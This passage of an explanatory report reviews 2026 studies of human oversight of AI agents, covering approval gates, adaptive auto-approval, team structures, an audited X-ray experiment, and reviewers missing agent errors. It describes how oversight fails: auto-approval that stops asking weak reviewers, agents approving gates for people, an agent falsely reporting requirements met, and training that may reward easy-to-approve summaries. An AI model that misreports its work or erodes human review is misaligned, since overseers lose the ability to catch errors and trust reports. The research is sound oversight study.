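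Thorough had more pauses than CoPilot and much worse results, which fits the view that the position of pauses matters. If Thorough's phases end where Liu and colleagues divide them in their list of stages, only one of its eight pauses, the one after the hypotheses, matches one of CoPilot's. It would have had no pause for the experiment design, the result analysis, the draft or the final check.

Step-by-Step's result is harder to explain. It pauses at all of CoPilot's stages and at 17 others, and Liu and colleagues write that each regime received the same input at the stages it covers. It should then have done about as well as CoPilot, unless the extra approvals did harm. They suggest that approvals at unimportant stages add noise, but they don't show how a bare "approved" would lower a paper's score by two points. They also describe Step-by-Step's interventions as mostly approvals, so its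 agents may have received less advice. If so, the result shows that advice helps more than bare approval, but it doesn't settle how many approval stages a pipeline should have. The counts of interventions are uncertain too. Liu and colleagues give six for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step in one place, and 19 and 29 in another. The second pair would make the contrast between light and heavy oversight far weaker.

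Extra computing time can replace some human help. In another test, Liu and colleagues ran the autonomous pipeline three times on each topic and kept the best paper. It finished all ten topics with a mean score of 5.62, higher than Gate-Only or Step-by-Step did in single runs, although only three papers reached the threshold. A run costs $3 to $15 in model use, so two more runs would often be cheaper than an hour of a researcher's time. But they don't replace the advice given in CoPilot, whose papers scored well above 5.62 without any reruns.

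### SmartPause

CoPilot also includes SmartPause, a rule that adds a pause at any stage where the estimated uncertainty of the output exceeds a threshold. The threshold adapts to the researcher's past decisions, so the pipeline pauses more often at stages where the researcher has frequently overridden it and continues without pausing where the researcher has usually approved.

AutoResearchClaw's manual, the *Human-in-the-Loop Co-Pilot Guide*, lists four inputs to the rule: a quality score for the output, the importance of the stage, the share of past outputs the reviewer rejected at that stage, and the system's confidence. After five or more runs, the software adapts to its reviewer and starts automatically approving stages that the reviewer has always approved.

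This approach bases escalation partly on past approvals, which would save reviewers' attention at stages where the agents are actually reliable. It could also have stopped the autonomous cross-validation run, in which the software had already flagged the identical results. Its weakness is that it treats approvals as evidence of quality, but the software can't distinguish an approval given because the output is sound from one given because the reviewer missed an error.

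The formula for the value of an oversight point helps to show the size of the problem. A reviewer objects to an output with probability

r = p·d + (1 − p)·f

where p is the chance of an error, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The chance that she approves the first five outputs in a row is (1 − r)⁵. With the earlier figures (p = 0.2, d = 0.6, f = 0.05), r is 0.16 and the chance is 42%. If she finds only 30% of errors, r falls to 0.10 and the chance rises to 59%. So the worse a reviewer is at finding errors, the sooner the software is likely to stop asking her, and one output in five still contains an error. A company that uses such a rule therefore still needs random audits and planted errors at the stages that the software now approves.

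None of the seven regimes isolates SmartPause, so its effect on the papers is unknown. Scripted approvals also can't show where a real researcher would object, and the rule depends on that information.

### PaperClaw: a smaller gain from guidance

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement*, tested guidance in a similar system, PaperClaw, and found a much smaller effect. PaperClaw's agents choose an idea in a field of research, test hypotheses about it one at a time, and write a paper once they have enough evidence. They set the criteria for success before each test. A person can redirect the next hypothesis or ask for changes at any point, and the software then reruns only the affected stages.

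An AI judge, Claude, scored two PaperClaw papers, one completed autonomously and one guided by a person. Both received 7.0 for soundness and 7.5 for experimental rigour, but the guided paper scored higher for clarity (8.0 against 7.1). Ye and colleagues describe the overall result as a tie at 7.0, although their table gives the autonomous paper 6.5. Another autonomous run stalled after a feasibility check, and its draft, which contained no measured results, scored 3.0. Ye and colleagues conclude that guidance mainly improves the weakest runs.

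This evidence is thin because the two completed papers were on different topics and came from the project's own published examples. Ye and colleagues also don't report a person completing a stalled run, so it is a reasonable guess that guidance would rescue one. AutoResearchClaw offers little support for that guess, because CoPilot and Full-Auto each finished eight papers. Guidance in that experiment improved papers that the pipeline could finish anyway.

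Ye and colleagues also had Claude score AutoResearchClaw's published example papers. It gave them 4.3 overall, far below the 7.27 that Liu and colleagues report for CoPilot. Ye and colleagues were assessing a competitor, and they don't say which regime produced the examples. Still, it would be unwise to treat a 7 from one AI judge as equal to a 7 from another. Comparisons within one experiment are safer, but PaperClaw's comparison rests on one paper of each kind.

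### Process loss in a team of three

All these tests assume one adviser whose advice reaches the agents. In a company, several people may each know something relevant, and somebody has to make sure that their knowledge changes the analysis. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner used the term process loss for what a group loses when it coordinates badly:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

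Potential productivity is what the group could achieve if it made full use of its members' abilities. In the customer example, the billing manager might mention the March product move in a meeting about something else. If nobody then changes the plan, the group gets the wrong answer even though it has all the knowledge it needs.

In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) looked for process loss in simulated teams. The teams worked on 38 archaeology tasks, each with a set of data tables and a question such as "In which century did copper have its first peak?" Members could exchange messages, run code and edit a shared answer, which an AI judge scored from 0 to 1.

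Every team had one AI agent and up to two simulated people. One played a data analyst, told to concentrate on variables, filters and calculations. The other played a researcher, told to focus on the meaning of the question, for instance whether the answer should be the first peak or the highest one. Kotalwar and colleagues tested the agent alone and in three teams: with the analyst, with the researcher, and with both. They organised each team in four ways, which made 13 arrangements and, with three attempts at each task, 1,482 sessions.

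The lone agent scored 0.71. The score was 0.69 with the analyst added, 0.68 with the researcher, and 0.63 with both. The team of three exchanged more messages than the teams of two, and its simulated people did more work, but it scored lower.

The copper question shows how useful advice can fail to produce a correct answer. In a team of two without added structure, the analyst asked for broader evidence and for a check that the answer matched the question, but the agent was not required to comply. It smoothed the data, looked for a peak and answered the 9th century BCE, while the reference answer was the 35th. In a team with approval gates, the analyst checked the criterion for a peak before the agent compared candidates, and the agent revised its calculation before it wrote the answer.

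### Memory and gates, separately and together

Kotalwar and colleagues added two kinds of structure, shared memory and gates. With shared memory, the team members first discuss the task and record who knows what, who will do what, and what evidence the answer needs. They can consult this record later but not change it. With gates, a particular member must approve certain actions. Kotalwar and colleagues took the idea of gates partly from AutoResearchClaw, but in their full version the team itself decides which actions need approval, and from whom, while it builds the shared memory.

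The researchers also tested each part separately. In the gates-only version, they assigned the owners in advance by type of action.

| Structure | Agent and analyst | Agent and researcher | All three | Messages, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 6.1 |
| Shared memory only | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 15 |
| Gates with preassigned owners | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 6.5 |
| Shared memory and gates with owners chosen by the team | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 18 |

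In the team of three, shared memory alone raised the score by 0.06 and preassigned gates alone raised it by 0.01. The full version, which combines shared memory with gates and lets the team choose the owners, raised it by 0.13. Kotalwar and colleagues suggest that the memory gives the team a basis for assigning responsibilities and the gates make those responsibilities binding. That explanation is sensible, but letting the team choose the owners may also have contributed. Testing shared memory with preassigned gates would have shown how much that choice matters.

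In the two-member teams, the full structure added little to preassigned gates alone. These teams had only one possible reviewer, so there was little to negotiate about who reviews. With the analyst, preassigned gates scored 0.74 and the full structure 0.72. With the researcher, the scores were 0.71 and 0.73.

All of these differences are uncertain. The scores' standard errors, which estimate how far they might be off by chance, range from 0.05 to 0.07. If the scores for different arrangements are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.28 for the gain of 0.13, and from about −0.23 to 0.07 for the drop from 0.71 to 0.63. Each arrangement faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might narrow these intervals, but Kotalwar and colleagues don't report one.

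They claim only that the drop is consistent with process loss. The best team beat the lone agent by only 0.05, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a separate measure of how well the evidence in the session supported the answer, the lone agent had the highest average, at 0.28, while no team averaged more than 0.25. The structure seems to have made up for losses from working as a group, but there is little sign that the group then did better than one agent.

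### The colleagues were copies of the agent

The agent, the analyst and the researcher all ran on the same language model, DeepSeek V3.2, and differed only in their instructions. The simulated researcher had no archaeological knowledge that the agent lacked, and none of them had anything like the billing manager's memory of the product move. Extra members therefore added coordination work but hardly any new knowledge. A team with real experts might gain more from each additional member.

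Real people would also behave differently at a gate. Identical models may share the same blind spots, so a simulated colleague could approve a mistake that an archaeologist would notice. But a simulated colleague also answers at once and doesn't lose interest after many requests. Kotalwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulated people reproduced important patterns in real people's behaviour, but they warn that the simulations may have quirks. They see the method as a cheap way to find ideas worth testing on people.

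The design also let the agent see what everyone had done, while each simulated person saw only the messages and their own actions. People who work with agents often face the same disadvantage, since they rarely read the full log. This difference may be one reason why shared memory helped the team of three, so some of the benefit might disappear if everyone could see everything.

The gain could have come from planning rather than teamwork. The shared memory made team members write down a plan and the evidence they needed before starting. A lone agent could do the same, but Kotalwar and colleagues didn't test one that did.

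### How many gates, when and whose

Neither experiment supports asking for approval at every step. On AutoResearchClaw's ten topics, full autonomy produced two accepted papers, Gate-Only produced five with three pauses, and CoPilot produced seven with six pauses. A company could reasonably start with about three gates and add more where it finds errors getting through, as long as the reviewer has something specific to decide at each one.

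AutoResearchClaw's guide estimates that a person spends 30 to 60 minutes on a run, compared with two to four hours of work by the agents. At that rate, ten CoPilot runs would take five to ten hours of a researcher's time and yield five more accepted papers than full autonomy, or one to two hours per extra paper, if the researcher's advice is as good as the scripts' was. Waiting for the researcher to respond could take longer than the researcher's work. In one of the guide's examples, a run that starts at six in the evening stops for approval at 18:42 and waits until the next morning. If a reviewer takes two hours on average to respond, six pauses add 12 hours to a run that would otherwise finish in an afternoon.

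AutoResearchClaw's results favour combining early and late gates. Liu and colleagues' cross-validation example suggests that a review would also be useful after the first results arrive and before anyone writes them up. A reviewer who asked then whether the eight methods differed at all could have sent the agents back, and the only extra work would have been a rerun.

Only Kotalwar and colleagues tested ownership, and their result applies mainly where several people could review the same step. In the customer example, the sales director should approve the definition of a lost customer and the billing manager the choice of table. They also need a shared record, agreed beforehand, of what each is checking, because gates with preassigned owners hardly helped the team of three without one. Otherwise the director may assume the billing manager has looked at the dates, while the billing manager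 assumes somebody in sales already knows about the move.

AutoResearchClaw doesn't ensure that the owner is a person, since it lets another AI agent review the work and approve a gate. That removes the wait, and a good reviewing agent may catch some errors, but the company then has a recorded approval that no person gave.

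## An X-ray experiment: who proposed, decided and corrected

The two experiments on approval gates used substitutes for live people. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) recorded what a real scientist did during three sessions with a team of agents called VISION-CC. The team controlled an instrument at a synchrotron, a source of intense X-rays. AI models then analysed the complete transcripts to identify who had proposed, decided and corrected what.

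### Mapping a film of nanorods

The main sample was a thin film of semiconductor rods too small to see under an ordinary microscope. In some parts of the film the rods lie flat in layers, and in others they stand upright and pack in hexagons. X-rays that pass through the film scatter into a pattern on a detector. The pattern looks the same after half a turn if the rods are lying flat, and after a sixth of a turn if they are standing. The scientist wanted to know where each arrangement occurs and which way the rods point.

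The beam covers a spot only 0.1 to 0.2 mm wide, so a full map takes many measurements, and time on a synchrotron is scarce. In an autonomous experiment, software chooses each spot in the light of the results so far. VISION-CC used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the signal at places nobody has measured yet and how uncertain each estimate is. A rule then gives every candidate spot a score, and the instrument measures the spot with the highest one. One of the rules the team used, the upper confidence bound, is in its usual form

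score = μ + βσ

where μ is the estimated signal, σ is the uncertainty and β is a number that the user picks. Suppose spot A has an estimate of 80 and an uncertainty of 2, and spot B has an estimate of 60 and an uncertainty of 15. With β = 1, A wins by 82 to 75. With β = 2, B wins by 90 to 84. A low β favours a closer look at strong regions and a high β favours exploring unknown ones, and no calculation settles which of the two the scientist wants.

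The scientist also changed the aim as results came in. The team first looked for strong signals, and by the third session the loop was following the orientation of two coexisting structures.

### The agents and the scientific software

The scientist typed instructions to a team lead, which divided the work among four specialist agents. The operator ran the instrument, the analyst turned detector images into numbers, a steering agent managed the Gaussian process, and the writer made plots and reports. The agents ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, in Claude Code.

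Once the agents had started the measuring loop, three ordinary programs, not the language models, picked each spot and did the physics, passing text files to one another. The steering program wrote down the next position, the instrument program moved the sample and took an image, and the analysis program extracted the numbers, which the steering program used to update its estimates.

The agents wrote and revised these programs, making 445 edits over the three sessions. For the scientific calculations, they used software that physicists and mathematicians had already validated, such as gpCAM for the Gaussian process and SciAnalysis for the images. When they needed a material's X-ray properties, they queried a tool backed by a peer-reviewed database instead of relying on the model's memory. These tools make the individual calculations easier to trust, but the agents can still make mistakes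 in the surrounding code or calculate the wrong thing.

The scientist could cut the agents off from the instrument at any time by closing one program, and the usual limits on the motors still applied. The operator agent asked for approval more often than necessary, even for a slight change to a sample's name.

*VISION* (2024) describes an earlier assistant at the same station that let users talk to the instrument in ordinary language and sent it commands by simulating keystrokes. VISION-CC's agents also build the experiment and rebuild it when the scientist changes the goal.

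### Rebuilding decisions from the transcripts

Laboratories usually keep their data files, but these contain little about the reasons for people's decisions. In *Beyond FAIR Data*, Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this they could recover from about 118,000 timestamped records that one microscope produced between 2023 and 2026. In sessions that seemed to have been run by hand, the researchers could see when the operator zoomed, moved or took the same image again with new settings. These retries took 32% of the measuring time. Each one implies that somebody judged the previous image inadequate, but no file included the reason, and the archive didn't record whether a person or a program was in control. Kalinin and colleagues conclude that laboratories should record decisions as they happen, including the evidence, the options and any human override.

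A team that communicates in writing already produces part of that record. VISION-CC's transcripts contain 4,794 messages. Two AI raters labelled each message by its main purpose, such as proposing an idea, making a decision or asking a question, and a third settled disagreements. Because one message can contain several ideas, decisions, findings or corrections, the audit software then extracted these individually, 4,841 in all. In the third session, for example, the team lead sent only 42 messages whose main purpose was to propose an idea, but it proposed 283 ideas.

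The software then linked each idea to the decision about it, to any change in the code and to any finding the new code produced. For each correction, it identified who introduced the error, who first caught it and who reported the repair.

The audit used Claude Opus 5.5, so Luthra and colleagues compared samples of its labels with those of two people and two OpenAI models. (The people's initials match those of two of the paper's authors, so they probably weren't outsiders.) The comparison uses Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

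κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The two people agreed on the main purpose of 57% of 60 sampled messages. Chance would have produced about 19%, so κ is 0.38/0.81, or 0.47, a moderate level of agreement. The audit's ratings matched each person's about equally well. Its own two raters reached 0.90 or more with each other, but that shows only that they apply the definitions consistently. The sample deliberately included 17 hard cases, which lowers the human figures.

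Agreement was worst on whether a message contained interpretation or judgement. Luthra and colleagues report that 61% to 67% of all messages did, but this figure depends heavily on the definition. Two people who checked a sample of 51 ideas, decisions, findings and corrections put the share at 65% and 49%, compared with 90% in the audit. The models counted any trace of interpretation, while the people tended to require that it made up most of the message.

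Nobody has a set of transcripts with known correct answers for testing such audits. *AgentTrails* (2026), which presents another way to reconstruct provenance from agents' logs, lists this among its open problems. Imperfect records still help to find faults. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a classifier that looked for four kinds of flaw in AI-run research did hardly better than chance with the finished paper alone, but far better with the logs and code.

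### Who proposed and who decided

The table gives the scientist's share of the work in each session.

| The scientist's share of | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text written | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Messages sent | 19% | 16% | 17% |
| Ideas proposed | 21% | 20% | 21% |
| All decisions | 38% | 31% | 35% |
| Ideas that someone other than the proposer decided | 55% | 51% | 51% |

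The scientist wrote roughly 18,000 of the 6.6 million tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word) but made about a third of the decisions. The last row leaves out ideas that participants decided for themselves. Over the three sessions, 647 ideas went to another participant for a decision, and the scientist made the first decision on 337 of them.

The team lead proposed 749 of the ideas that received a decision, and according to the published counts it made the first decision on 461 of them itself. Some of those 461 ideas must have been trivial, and others may have mattered a good deal. The audit counts a new file name and a new scientific aim as one decision each, so a laboratory can't use the shares to judge whether the right decisions reached its scientist.

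Between 52% and 62% of the scientist's decisions drew on an idea or evidence from the agents, most often an idea from the team lead. Across all participants, 44% to 52% of decisions drew on someone else's idea or evidence. These links are less certain than the simple counts. A human checker accepted only 8 of 13 sampled decision chains, although the OpenAI models accepted about 85% of a much larger sample. Even counting only the chains that both OpenAI models confirmed, 37% to 46% of all decisions drew on someone else.

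The scientist's ideas were more likely to change the code. Between 48% and 61% of them did so, compared with 36% to 45% of the team lead's and 25% to 30% of the specialists'. That could mean that the scientist had better ideas, but agents also tend to do what the person in charge asks. One check is to count only ideas that reached the code. By the published figures, 54% of the scientist's then led to a finding, compared with 66% of the team lead's and 65% of the specialists'. So the scientist's advantage came from getting ideas carried out, and there is no sign that those ideas produced findings more reliably once the agents had acted on them. (Some of the scientist's requests may have been harder to fulfil.)

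Nobody ran the same experiments with the agents alone or with people alone, so the sessions provide only T, the combined result in the test for synergy, and Luthra and colleagues didn't grade it. The transcripts therefore show what the scientist contributed, but not how much worse the maps would have been without it.

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to trace contributions in 638 conversations between people and chatbots. People did 75% to 89% of the work of shaping the goals, and the models' share rose as the goals became more detailed. The scientist's 20% to 21% of ideas isn't directly comparable, because VISION-CC's audit also counts technical suggestions that agents made to one another. In both studies, people had most influence over direction and the models supplied much of the detail.

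People also misjudge their own contributions. In a separate study by Kim and colleagues, ten participants saw an analysis of their own conversations with AI, and their estimates of who had contributed what then moved by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. An organisation that wants to use such records to help assign responsibility therefore can't replace them with participants' recollections.

### A setting that had no effect

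In the third session, the configuration allowed the loop to place measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The team lead checked and confirmed this minimum step. But the scientist saw in the writer's plot that the measured positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, so the setting was correct but had no effect. The steering agent then found the fault in the program and repaired it.

The team lead had verified the setting, but the plot showed what the instrument had done. The fault may not have done much harm, since the beam is wider than either distance, but a similar one in a company's pipeline could. For example, a filter meant to remove test accounts might appear in the configuration but never run. A reviewer approving the configuration would miss this, but might catch it by looking at the resulting list of customers.

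A short program could have caught the fault by comparing the logged positions with the setting. Luthra and colleagues recommend such automatic checks for operational matters and human judgement for scientific interpretation. But somebody has to think of the check, and a person looking at a plot can notice a problem that nobody anticipated.

Agents can also learn something from plots. In the same session, the scientist noticed that measurement 460 seemed to have an extra peak. This prompted the analyst to look for the peak, but its first script missed it. The analyst then looked at an image of the measurement overlaid on its neighbours, saw roughly where the peak was and wrote a second script that located it. The team later used the peak to choose where to measure.

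### Errors the scientist caught and errors the agents caught

The audit found 392 corrections. The table adds up the published counts for the three sessions, with the four specialists as one group.

| Who introduced the error | Errors | Scientist caught | Team lead caught | Specialists caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 2 | 14 | 5 |
| Team lead | 190 | 27 | 88 | 75 |
| Specialists | 145 | 26 | 66 | 53 |
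| No identified source | 36 | 2 | 8 | 26 |
| All | 392 | 57 | 176 | 159 |

Agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 errors. Most were slips, such as the wrong data folder or a value that was off by a factor of ten. The scientist once thought the team had collected no data yet, and the team lead pointed to the files on disk. Another time, the scientist gave the nominal distance from the sample to the detector, and the analyst used a calibration measurement to show that it was inaccurate. Agents could settle all of these by comparing a statement with a file, a calculation or a measurement.

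*Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a research agent that improves itself, contains similar cases. In one, the agents reported that a program the human operator had supplied to check their results crashed because it still contained placeholders.

The scientist often caught errors because the results didn't look as they should. The scientist noticed from the results that the measurements had drifted towards the hexagonal structure, when the aim was to study the layered one. The team lead and the steering agent then found a bias in the rule for choosing spots. The scientist also spotted fitted orientations where the data had no valid peak to fit, and one strange orientation value that the team lead traced to the wrong image. The scientist almost never made the repairs, with only one credited to them in the audit across three sessions.

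This contrast is based on examples rather than a count of each kind of error. It is consistent, though, with how often the scientist caught the specialists' recorded errors: 12% in each of the first two sessions and 26% in the third, which involved the most complex analysis.

None of these percentages is a detection rate, because the audit only includes errors that somebody caught.

Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two participants, which includes cases where one agent caught another's mistake. In only 7% to 13% of cases did the same participant introduce, catch and repair the error. Between 32% and 41% of corrections needed no repair because the error was a mistaken statement, such as a misread result, and not a fault in the code. When Luthra and colleagues count only the chains that both OpenAI models confirmed, the share involving at least two participants is similar,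 at 58% to 70%.

In the second session, the scientist caught 9% of all errors and the specialists caught 51%. During that session, the team lead had a fifth of its usual context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The software replaced its earlier conversation with a summary 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other sessions. Specialists corrected many of the lead's statements about their own programs. It is plausible that the summaries caused these errors, but one session is not enough to prove it.

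### Faster changes to the experiment

Before VISION-CC, setting up a basic autonomous experiment at this station took about six hours and usually required three experts, in measurement, analysis and optimisation. Simple changes took a few hours each, and complex ones could wait months for the next visit. With the agents, one scientist could set up and change the experiment.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
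|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up before the first autonomous measurement | 113 min | 100 min | 133 min |
| Requested changes that the team put into use | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Median time from request to first measurement | 15 min | 22 min | 53 min |
| Median time from final approval to first measurement | 11 min | 17 min | 14 min |

The set-ups averaged just under two hours. The comparison with six hours is rough because the older figure is the beamline team's estimate, not a timed trial of the same task. The new figure also excludes the time spent writing the domain-knowledge files that the agents used. Luthra and colleagues expect a basic set-up to take about an hour in future, but they calculated this by adding the shortest time for each step from three different sessions, and real set-ups will seldom go that well at every step.

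The larger benefit is probably being able to change the loop during an experiment. Across all 23 changes, the median time from the scientist's request to the first measurement with the changed loop was 22 minutes. In the second session, switching to a different rule for choosing spots took 21 minutes. In the third, making the loop follow two orientations at once took 47 minutes, which would previously have required substantial expert work. A scientist who can test an idea within the hour can change direction when the data look odd, so the speed may make human judgement more useful as well as easier to apply.

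All these times come from one scientist using one agent platform at one beamline. A less experienced user might take longer to see what to ask for, and a more hesitant one might take longer to approve it. In the third session the median was 53 minutes from the request but only 14 from the final approval, so much of the delay seems to have come before that approval. The agents were planning, coding and testing during that period, and may at times have been waiting for the scientist, but the medians don't separate work from waiting. Kalinin and colleagues propose that instruments log human reasoning, agent reasoning and waiting separately. A laboratory could then see whether it needs faster agents or a scientist with fewer interruptions.

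## What reviewers of agents' work notice and miss

The X-ray audit could count only the errors that somebody caught. To measure a detection rate, researchers have to know where the errors are before anyone looks. Two groups ran studies this way in 2026, one with a web-search agent and the other with a coding agent. Reviewers missed about half of the errors, and they were often confident when they did.

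### Checking a web agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that browses websites, runs code and handles files for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents.

In the first study, participants gave Magentic-UI three tasks at once. It displayed its plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed the estimate, but none of the three got the right answer.

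Participants found the log long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the log only if something seemed wrong. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions. Another was a short written justification with links to screenshots. The last was a checklist of the requirements for a right answer, with a list of the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests. With each display, participants saw three finished tasks, two of which had wrong answers.

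| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Justification with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

The percentages imply 23 judgements of wrong answers per display, so the checklist's lead over the flowchart amounts to six judgements. Each display also had its own tasks, which may not have been equally hard. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because a sensible series of steps can still contain a wrong price. The plan in the customer example also looks reasonable.

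In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full log, so that clicking a requirement opened the relevant passage or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the existing display for four answers and the new one for the other four. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Existing display | New display |
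|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers that participants rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when they found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when they found an error (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display, but only because participants stopped rejecting right answers. They caught 54% of errors with either display. They found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new one, but the study was so small that this difference could be due to chance.

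The rise in confidence is more worrying. It was largest for the errors that participants missed, although the 95% interval for that rise only just excludes no effect. With the new display, participants were also more confident about the errors they missed than about those they found. The researchers wrote the checklist from the agent's account of its work, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks added to the false confidence.

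Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use.

### Confident reviewers of a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python. Each participant had an agent write six short programs, in two rounds of three. In each round, one program was correct, one had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and one had a defect that the check didn't detect. Participants had to run the check and were told that it covered only basic functions. They could also read and edit the code, test it with their own inputs and question the agent.

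Participants repaired 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. On 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not. Dissanayake and colleagues assessed how close each review came to such a test.

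| Outcome of the review | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant ran only the required check | 6 |
| Participant added only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Participant tested for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect but didn't repair it | 4 |
| Participant found the defect with a relevant test and repaired it | 26 |
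| Participant repaired the defect in another way | 2 |

In most of the failed reviews, participants did some checking, but they didn't check for the errors this particular program could make. A company that counts completed reviews would record nearly all of these as complete.

A reviewer's confidence would not help the company choose which approvals to recheck. In the second round, average confidence was 4.2 for repaired defects and 3.9 for the rest. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful, because the same person usually gave a higher rating to the task where they caught the defect. Reviews that ended in a repair averaged 10.8 minutes and the others 5.8, but part of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

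The 39% is an average over very different cases. Participants repaired 8% of the defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. Beginners repaired 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Detection rates therefore depend on the error and the reviewer, so a company can't treat 39% as a constant in the formula for the value of an oversight point.

The experiment differed from ordinary work in ways that could raise or lower the rate. Two-thirds of the programs were faulty, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than a reliable pipeline would. But mistakes had no consequences for them, and one participant reported putting in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant.

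### What makes people look harder

Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether an obvious failure makes people more careful. Participants repaired 12 of 24 hidden defects when the program just before had failed its check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came between the failure and the defect. The researchers suggest that people pay more attention after a failure but become less attentive again after a single success.

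That reading needs caution. Participants repaired about 39% of the hidden defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so a failure just beforehand raised the rate by only about 11 percentage points. Most of the contrast comes from the low repair rate after a correct program, which is based on six people. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

Feedback may have helped more. After the first round, participants learned how their three programs had performed. They then repaired 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%. They chose more relevant tests and were better at recognising what the results meant, though they didn't check more often. Their average confidence hardly changed. Since everyone received the feedback, some of the improvement may be due to practice. The improvement is consistent with the correlation between feedback and synergy that Berger and colleagues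 found.

### Bias, fatigue and lost awareness

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects such failures to three problems that researchers have long studied in other kinds of automation. The evidence that these problems affect people who review agents is stronger for some than for others.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Participants in the third web study accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, which is consistent with automation bias. But people also miss mistakes in a colleague's work. Neither experiment had a group that reviewed the same work believing a person had done it, so it is unclear how many of the misses were due to the bias.

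Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests for approval that they stop reading them closely. Mitchell and colleagues say it is common among users of agents but give no rate. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code more often let it run without approval, which could reflect fatigue or well-founded trust. People in the coding experiment got better over six tasks, so the experiment was probably too short to show fatigue.

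Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what it means for the task. The aquarium task provides a small measure of it. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two of the 12 participants noticed. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. The rest had two other tasks running.

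These experiments show that people miss errors in agents' work during a single session, often without realising it. The claim that reviewers get worse over weeks or months of mostly good output still relies on research into aviation and other older automation, where operators monitored reliable systems less closely and found it harder to step in. It is reasonable to expect the same of people reviewing agents' work, although reading an analysis report is a different task from watching cockpit instruments.

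### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation undermines the people who supervise it, an effect she called an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less its operators practise and the less they know about its current state. They still have to take over when something unusual happens, which is when they need the most skill.

Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also warn of a possible feedback loop, which they do not claim to have observed. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired reviewer's quick "yes" counts as a success, so training may favour fluent, confident summaries that are easy to approve.

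The argument holds only if unskilled people are worse supervisors and working with agents reduces skill. Dissanayake and colleagues' results support the first claim, since advanced programmers repaired more than three times as large a share of the hidden defects as beginners. The second claim has less support. In the same experiment, people who often delegated work to agents did no worse than people who seldom did, but that comparison can't show whether anyone's skill had changed, and 36 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

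Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for loss of skill comes mainly from studies of other uses of AI, such as an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite developers' own accounts. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment, and one described their own coding skills as "getting rusty". To test the claim properly, researchers would have to follow the same analysts for months and have them do some analyses unaided.

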